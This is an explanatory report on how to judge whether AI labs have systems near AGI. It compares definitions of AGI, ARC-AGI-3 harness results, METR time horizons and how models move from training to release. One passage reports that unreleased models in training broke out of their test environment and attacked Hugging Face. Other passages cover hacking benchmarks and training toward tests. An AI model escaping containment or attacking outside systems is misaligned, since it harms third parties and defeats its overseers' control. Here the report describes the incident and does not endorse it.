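# Do AI labs already possess systems close to artificial general intelligence, and how would outsiders tell?

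## What counts as AGI, and what labs keep unreleased

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches people across a very wide range of intellectual work, unlike a chess program, which does one thing well. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. AGI was a distant research goal for most of the time since, but by late 2026 people were arguing about whether products already on sale qualified. Large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text, can now write software, operate computers and prove new theorems. Executives at the companies that build them disagree publicly about whether they have reached AGI.

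The dispute combines two questions, how close the best systems are to AGI and whether those systems are unreleased. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, always have some models that nobody outside the company can use. A lab's lead is how far the best of these is ahead of the best public model, measured in months of progress. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since a lab might have a long lead and still be far from AGI, or the models on sale might already meet some definition of AGI while the labs have nothing much better unreleased.

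### What each definition would have someone measure

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, a company trying to build it: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would require listing the work people do for pay, deciding how much of it counts as "most", and finding out where a largely unsupervised AI system outperforms the people who do it now. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some signs of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no well-defined economic value. They also read the wording as implying that a system must be deployed in the economy before it can count as AGI.

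Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed their own scale, which rates systems on performance and generality. Performance compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" means the 50th percentile or better, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The level below Competent, "Emerging", covers systems about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Generality is the range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, on which the system performs at a given level. A Competent AGI therefore does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues thought this level best matched many older ideas of AGI, and they placed the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. They did not settle which tasks to include or what share of them a system must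 pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale treats a system as either narrow or general, and would instead use five grades of generality.

On the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, AGI depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so an unreleased model could qualify. They wrote that no "public systems" had yet reached Competent AGI, which leaves open whether an unreleased one had.

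In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, described what the missing tests might look like. They divided cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. A tester would give the same private tasks to the system and to a large sample of adults, under the same conditions, and an independent party would audit the tasks and the results. The tester would then work out what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty, which gives a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues drew such profiles only for hypothetical systems, and reported large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

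François Chollet, an AI researcher, had objected years earlier to grading systems by skill at all. He argued that a developer with unlimited training data can make a system skilled at almost any task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he instead defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much it had practiced and how hard it was to generalize to the new task. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests descended from his paper, makes the same argument against the economic definition of AGI in its *ARC-AGI Series*. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Testing for AGI under this definition means comparing how much experience a person and a machine each need to learn something new to both.

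ARC Prize's current test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small abstract games without instructions, and counts the actions a player takes. About 500 members of the public supplied the human baseline. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it ran with software suited to OpenAI's way of managing memory. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It still declined to call the model AGI because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

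*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence based on a century of psychological test results, and weights them equally. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their results show how the scoring works. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories, and a system that retains nothing new can score at most 90%. The definition deliberately excludes physical skills and specialized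 job knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging AGI claims, points out that the definition does not make clear whether doing well when prompted is enough to qualify as AGI.

Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare AI with. OpenAI's charter implies the people who do the job now. Morris and colleagues used adults with the relevant skill, Burnell and colleagues a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, and Hendrycks and colleagues one well-educated adult. Beating the median high-school graduate at chemistry is much easier than beating the median chemist, so the same test result can support a claim of AGI under one definition and count against it under another.

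### The theorem prover and the shop

An AI system could prove research-level theorems and still be unable to run a small shop. That ability and that limitation have both appeared in real systems, though in different models. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems in mathematics, with proofs that a computer could check, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay from the Chinese business site Huxiu on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI.

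The shop is Andon Market in San Francisco, which opened in April 2026. Andon Labs, a startup, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and told it to build a profitable business. After four months, Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and closed, and had excused 27 late arrivals.

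This is weak evidence about the strongest models. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that Luna started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic. Four months' rent alone comes to $30,000, which a human novice would have owed too. The same startup has also had more encouraging results. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), that machine, which the startup ran, led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. But suppose one system could do both the mathematics and the shopkeeping.

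| Definition | What to measure | Verdict on the theorem prover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Share of paid work at which it beats people, largely unsupervised | Not AGI, if the faults that sank the shop recur in most jobs |
| Morris and colleagues | Percentile among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Exceptional or better in mathematics; the overall level depends on how unusual the shop failure is |
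| Burnell and colleagues | Percentile among ordinary adults on each of ten faculties | A profile, probably with dips in executive functions and social cognition |
| ARC Prize | Experience needed to learn an unfamiliar skill | Open until someone teaches it shopkeeping and compares it with a human trainee |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Marks on tests of ten human abilities | Possibly AGI, since retail is not on the test |

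An AI system that ran a shop into bankruptcy could still be an AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because plenty of well-educated adults would also fail at retail. But if the shop failed because the system kept forgetting things, its poor memory would rule it out. Under the definition of Morris and colleagues, a single failed shop might or might not disqualify the system. They wrote that one can deny a system a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, but they also expected the pass mark to be a little below 100%, because individual people have gaps too.

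### Whether the word settles anything

Some people think arguing over the term AGI is a waste of time. Days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Sources podcast that AGI was "at best" a "very poorly defined term", and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. Formosa Deportiva reported the remark in an article mainly about his colleague Greg Brockman announcing an "AGI era". Earlier in 2026, Altman had rewritten OpenAI's principles to give AGI less prominence than the charter did, as heise online described in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term and speaks of "powerful AI".

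A great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to Huxiu, Microsoft was to lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared AGI, but the contract did not specify what counted as AGI. In 2023 the two companies added a second trigger, based on profits of around $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced the AGI condition with dates, 2032 for Microsoft's license and 2030 for revenue sharing.

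The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the fullest argument of this kind in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in 2025 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and whose effects were immediate, and expected neither to be true of AGI. They argued that people care about AGI because of its effects on the world, but any definition that can be checked in advance has to describe the system itself, and a system's abilities only loosely determine its effects. Those effects also depend on new products, training, laws and how much authority people give the machine. For earlier technologies such as electricity, these adjustments took decades.

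This view counts against OpenAI's definition. Kapoor and Narayanan called it a category error to test in a lab whether a system outperforms people at their jobs, because the answer also depends on the workplace. For example, an AI cannot replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run trials on patients. Definitions based on human-like inner workings are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe, and definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to train for the benchmark. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a system can be identified as AGI only in retrospect, and that nobody should change their plans because of a company's announcement.

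The point about slow adoption is strong for the economy at large but weaker for a lab that uses its own model, because engineers there can use a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a customer. Kapoor and Narayanan thought other constraints would slow AI research, including limited computing power and the need for real-world data, but acknowledged that they might be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human contribution. They wanted early-warning systems for it, and noted that definitions of AGI do not capture it.

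Their critics would reply with something close to that concession. If "AGI" is vague, one can ask narrower questions, such as whether a lab's research could continue at the same pace without its human researchers, or whether a population of AI systems could keep itself running with no people at all. Labs already act on thresholds like these in some cases. Formosa Deportiva reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, its category for models whose hacking ability could lead to catastrophe, and limited access to those abilities. A narrow threshold can still be badly chosen, and companies can train toward it as they do toward any benchmark. But outsiders could show that a lab was wrong about whether its model had crossed one, which is very hard to do with a claim about AGI.

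### From training to release

Any of these standards could apply to a model that only its makers have used. According to Huxiu, Altman told *Time* in late August 2026 that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but by the end of the year would have an internal system he would call AGI. How outsiders might check such a statement depends on how far the model has moved through development and release.

Building a model begins with pretraining. Engineers feed enormous amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Outsiders normally learn almost nothing at this stage, beyond what they can guess from the size of the data centers.

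In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or solving a mathematics problem. A checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of a model's ability to carry out long jobs comes from this stage, which is usually just as private. The public heard about it in the summer of 2026 because of an accident. Unreleased OpenAI models in training broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, according to the report in Formosa Deportiva.

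Lab staff start using a model once it is useful, often while training and testing continue. This internal deployment covers coding, research and any other work the lab wants done, and it can last weeks, months or permanently. The lab decides what to tell outsiders. OpenAI announced its ten mathematical results almost five weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, mathematicians could check the proofs but could not ask the model their own questions.

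Safety testing looks for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving users. The lab's own staff do most of the testing and sometimes bring in outside testers. The lab generally publishes its own account of the findings on launch day. Some models are held back at this stage. OpenAI dropped the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

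Next, the lab gives restricted access to customers and researchers it selects. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and praised its ability to work on one job for days. Huxiu cautions that nearly all the favorable examples came from people with early access or a business relationship with OpenAI. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model went to "a limited set of organizations" on September 3, with paying subscribers and software developers to follow within days.

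People can test a model without the lab's permission only once it is publicly released, and their results may differ from the lab's. OpenAI reported on its launch page that Astra never strayed beyond its authorized target in a new safety test OpenAI had designed, while its predecessor, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. Live Science reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, gave Astra 61 points on its own set of general tests, the same score as its predecessor. Some abilities remain hidden even after release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse advanced hacking requests, so ordinary users who try to measure that skill mostly get refusals.

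### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders vary widely in how much they know. Before a model is released, the public, including most academics, journalists and investors, has little to go on beyond earlier models, what the labs publish, and leaks. The labs have long expected to publish less. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing.

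Contracted evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test labs' models, often before release. They can see abilities that are hidden in the public version. The lab decides which model they get and for how long, and its agreement with them may keep them from publishing some of what they learn. They also need the lab's goodwill to get access again.

Governments can also get access to models by agreement, as the UK's AI Security Institute does for testing. Unlike evaluators, they can pass laws that force labs to hand over information. What officials learn may stay confidential, so a government could be aware of a powerful unreleased model for months without its citizens knowing.

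## The case that AGI has already arrived

The view that AGI is already here had two prominent public defences in 2026, one from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one from four academics writing in a scientific journal. Brockman briefed reporters on September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition.

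Some news outlets reported this more strongly than others. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) said Brockman told reporters that Astra qualifies as AGI, but his quoted words are more tentative. At the briefing he said, "I think it might be about this model," and Gizmodo, citing Wired, quoted him as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people looking back in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about this time. Android Authority pointed out that OpenAI itself was not officially calling Astra AGI.

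Brockman had been more specific before the launch. In an interview transcribed on Versolexis, he predicted that AGI would come within a couple of years. He said it would still be "jagged", much better at some things than at others, but would at a minimum be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Outsiders can test at least part of this claim.

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that weaker models already had it. Of the four, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. In a passage quoted at the start of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They think people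 resist this conclusion because they are confused about the term and biased toward human forms of intelligence.

Their argument comes down to three steps:

1. People count as generally intelligent, although no person masters every intellectual task.
2. Current models match people across many unrelated fields.
3. So current models count as generally intelligent too.

### Gaps in people and gaps in models

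Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They set aside the view that nothing has it, which they find coherent but too remote from most discussion of AI. They then reject requirements that they think people wrongly attach to general intelligence. Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the article that a generally intelligent system need not master everything, think the way a human brain does, or be smarter than people.

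Most of this is hard to dispute. A surgeon who can't read music or file her own taxes is still generally intelligent, and it would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard. But she could learn to file her taxes in a few weeks, whereas a model's failure may last until its developer trains a new version. Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills depends on this difference, as does the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing long-term memories.

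Defenders of the argument reply that a person with profound amnesia can't store new memories either, but still reasons, converses and solves problems, and few would deny that such a person has general intelligence. This reply works if AGI is a claim about intelligence, but much less well if AGI means the ability to do most jobs, because most jobs require remembering what happened last week. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from this difference in definition, so benchmark scores won't resolve it.

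### Matching people across unrelated fields

Chen and colleagues described three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence rather than one decisive test. Johnson compares these tiers to the way people judge one another. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several subjects, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever make.

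Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which excerpts the article, includes some of their evidence. In a Turing test, judges chat by text and guess who is human. In a March 2025 test, they judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Language models had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped leading mathematicians prove theorems, and generated hypotheses that experiments later supported. Readers had preferred some of the models' literary writing to that of human experts.

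The Turing test result is the least useful of these for judging what a model can do. It shows that judges can no longer tell from a conversation which party is the machine, but a model can pass for an accountant in conversation without being able to do accounting work. The scientific results are better evidence, and they have become much stronger since February.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI systems and by people relying heavily on them. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record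 for a single year was four.

djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples because a machine can try candidates far faster than a person can. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Counts like this can be skewed because a company can choose which successes to publicize. In August, the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) judged that AI had probably accelerated mathematics but that the acceleration was hard to benchmark. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that is weak evidence of their value. METR suggested a "crude metric", the rate at which people solve problems from existing lists, such as Hilbert's problems and the Millennium Prize problems. djbinder's ranking by mentions also gives some protection against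 selective publicity, since the problems were famous before AI solved them.

The number of problems a model attempted also matters. On October 6 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000, so the model made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. They estimate the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. A success rate of one in eleven is more impressive than it sounds, because a single mathematician would not understand the statements of most of the 4,000 problems.

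In mathematics, then, AI has reached the top tier that Chen and colleagues described. But mathematics is one field and their argument needs many. OpenAI's launch page lists Astra's results in several others:

- On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Astra scored 96.0%.
- On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it scored 95.9%.
- On a test of turning printed string quartets into digital scores, it scored 0.84 out of 1, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 0.19.
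- On OSWorld 2.0, which sets tasks on an ordinary computer and gives partial credit, it scored 72.6%.
- On AutomationBench, which OpenAI groups under professional work, it scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for its predecessor.

No human would do well on all of these. But with scores of 73% on one set of computer tasks and 41% on another, Astra doesn't clearly meet Brockman's description of AGI as able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. It might if people score no higher, but the tables on the launch page compare Astra only with other AI models.

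A high score can also overstate ability when a model has seen similar material in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws had affected the result, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, though some of the drop may be because the newer flaws were harder. It still scored seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

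Number theory and hacking seem unrelated to people, but they may have a good deal in common for a model because answers in both can be checked. A proof checker can test a theorem, and an attack either breaks in or doesn't. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test of that name, argued that reasoning models can automate any domain where the model has enough background knowledge and training can supply exact feedback on correctness. If so, success in 20 checkable fields is weaker evidence of generality than it looks, since it may reflect one method applied 20 times. The literary results and Astra's reported gains in legal drafting fit this pattern less well, but the evidence for them is also weaker, consisting of readers' preferences and a customer's praise.

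### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is the best public evidence on the ability to learn something new. In each of its games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to work out both by experiment and then plan a route to the goal. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would not help. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

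The score depends on how few moves the player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level, roughly the median number of moves among people who finished it, and *a* is the number the AI system used, then

level score = (min(1.15, *h*/*a*))².

The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from inflating the total. Squaring penalizes extra moves, so a system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last is worth five times the first. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system stuck on the last of five levels gets at most two thirds. The overall score is the average across games.

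The score counts only moves in the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without a penalty. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs, but not how much computation it uses.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* took the low scores as a sign of a lasting weakness. It said that human reasoning does not depend on knowing a domain, whereas even the latest models showed "limited ability to cover novel domains", and it called this a key argument against AGI. Less than six months later, OpenAI was advertising a score of 99.9%.

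### What the two harnesses measured

ARC Prize ran Astra on its semi-private set of 55 games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

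| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two figures in most press coverage, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores under each harness and come from different effort settings. OpenAI's harness was also cheaper at every setting, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000 for the full set of games, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the other harness.

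The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew the harshest conclusion from the gap and added that OpenAI had revised five published metrics after the launch. The headline overstates the point. A harness can do work that the model would otherwise have to do. ARC Prize had earlier found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% either way, because the strategy the researchers had supplied did not transfer. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, helped on nearly every game in a set that the public has never seen, and OpenAI says they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

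The table also shows that Astra's results depended heavily on how long the model thought under the standard harness, but hardly at all under OpenAI's. With OpenAI's harness, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than it ever did under the standard one. So the model could work out the games, but it lost track when it had to rebuild its understanding from its own notes before each move. The people in the baseline didn't have to do this, because they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so OpenAI's harness is arguably fairer for a comparison with humans.

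The lower score is still meaningful, because deciding what to write down is an intellectual skill, one that someone handing over a job at the end of a shift needs. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, and Astra can't yet do so reliably. The standard harness is also better for comparing different companies' models. OpenAI's launch page lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but attaches its note about the harness only to Astra's score, so readers can't assume that all three models were tested under the same conditions.

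Neither harness shows what OpenAI trained Astra on. The foundation believes that frontier models had in effect been trained for its two earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colors, which nobody had given it. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games unlike the public ones, so training on the public ones helps less. But a lab could still generate thousands of small puzzle games and train on those, and outsiders have no way to check.

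Astra meets the foundation's standard of human efficiency when measured in moves, but falls far short of it in cost. OpenAI's harness at the "high" setting cost about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. However, prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling fast.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that saturating it (scoring so high that the test no longer separates strong models) would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It held that position in September and began planning harder tests, including ones for open-ended innovation. Chen and colleagues had already objected to this sort of response in February, writing that hypotheses that are narrowed after each success amount to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

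The complaint is partly fair here. The foundation calls the gap between AI and AGI a moving target by definition, and the weakness it identified in the spring had largely gone by September. But it had announced in advance that a perfect score would not settle the matter, and it published the result that contradicted its prediction. Chen and colleagues ask sceptics to name a test beforehand and accept the outcome, and the foundation did so, so their criticism applies better to people who never say what would change their minds.

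### Which definitions the evidence satisfies

The models of late 2026 have general intelligence by Chen and colleagues' definition, which is broad competence comparable to a person's, with gaps allowed. The case was arguable in February and is much stronger now. Anyone who still rejects it has to explain why the remaining gaps disqualify a machine when comparable gaps would not disqualify a person. The most promising candidate for a disqualifying gap is the models' inability to learn lastingly from experience.

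The scale from Morris and colleagues is harder to apply. Astra and its rivals are at or above the "Exceptional" level in mathematics and probably in several other subjects. But nobody has settled which tasks a system must perform to reach "Competent AGI", so people who think AGI has arrived can cite the breadth of the results, while critics can cite the 41% on AutomationBench.

The test from Hendrycks and colleagues depends largely on memory. Astra has an experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that keeps notes and lets the model search earlier parts of a long job. This may earn it some marks for retrieving information. It is unclear whether this counts as storing a memory or only as keeping searchable notes. The same question arose with the two harnesses, over minutes instead of weeks. The profile that Burnell and colleagues proposed also needs results on attention, metacognition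 and social cognition, which theorems and puzzle games don't provide.

The evidence bears least on the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most paid work. Brockman did not argue that Astra does this. To show that it does, OpenAI would have to compare the model with bookkeepers, nurse schedulers and claims adjusters doing their ordinary jobs over months, including dealing with colleagues who change their minds and customers who give incomplete information.

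## The case that today's systems fall well short

People who think AGI is still far off can accept all the recent theorems and test scores. They argue that models excel where a computer can check the answer, but do much worse at long, messy work that requires judgement, memory of what happened last month and a low error rate. Most paid work is like that, so on this view even the best theorem prover falls well short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

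Labs' training methods give some reason to expect this, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. The research group Epoch AI found a speed-up in AI progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on abilities that are harder to check.

How large the difference is depends mostly on how one reads a single measurement, the time horizon.

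### How METR measures a time horizon

METR proposed the time horizon in March 2025, because a benchmark score on its own gives little idea of what a model could do at work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR works it out in three steps:

1. It collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software. The shortest are questions about programming syntax that take seconds, and one of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take.
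2. A model attempts the same tasks, and a program marks the attempts. This gives a success rate for each task.
3. METR fits a curve to the success rates, which generally fall as the human time rises, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half. Both times are measured in human hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in far less time.

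The human timings are the weakest part of the method. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, estimates that METR had about three timings per task, mostly from its staff's professional contacts. METR paid these people by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it added bonuses for speed. They were also new to the code. When METR compared such people with its own engineers on problems from METR's codebase, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. A task rated at five hours might therefore take an hour for someone who regularly works on the code.

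Defenders of the graph reply that a constant error would not affect the trend. If every task takes a fifth of the recorded time, every horizon shrinks to a fifth and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the error probably isn't constant, because experts may save proportionally more time on long tasks. He's right that this would slow the trend, but it wouldn't stop it. If the true time grew only as the 0.8th power of the recorded time, for example, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.5 months.

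Long tasks cause a separate problem because METR has few of them and has timed people on even fewer. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR could no longer measure the model's limit precisely. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the limit at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task could change the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

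### What 80% and 99% reliability would require

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the METR graph uses a 50% success threshold, when few employers would keep someone who failed at half their assignments. He considers unreliability the models' main weakness and points out that there are no data at 95% or 99% success.

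METR does publish horizons at 80%, and the curve shows how they relate to the 50% figures. σ(*x*) equals 0.8 when *x* is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4. So if *t*₈₀ is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time,

β(ln *h* − ln *t*₈₀) = ln 4, which gives *t*₈₀ = *h* · exp(−ln 4/β).

For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, Marcus gives a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, and the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The ratio is about 4, so β is about 1. With β = 1, the curve simplifies to P = *h*/(*h* + *t*), and the odds of success are *h*/*t*, so halving the length of a task doubles the odds.

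| Success rate | Odds | Longest task for Claude Mythos Preview | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 51 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes | Extrapolation |

The horizon shrinks so sharply because 99% success means odds of 99 to 1, so the task has to be 99 times shorter than one the model completes half the time. The drop is also steep if the model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. In that case, a model that completes 16 hours' worth half the time completes only 14 minutes' worth 99% of the time.

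The bottom rows of the table are extrapolated beyond the data, and the 99% figure is very sensitive to the inputs. Had the 80% horizon been three hours instead of four, the 99% horizon would be under four minutes, and had it been five hours, about 20 minutes. Even a perfect model could not score above 99% if one task in a hundred were faulty. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range, which includes the extrapolated 99% horizon of ten minutes, human time is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of dependable work, but nobody knows what the 99% horizon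 is.

Requiring a 99% success rate can also be unfair to the models. METR takes its human times only from successful attempts, and nobody has shown that people would reach 99% on these tasks either.

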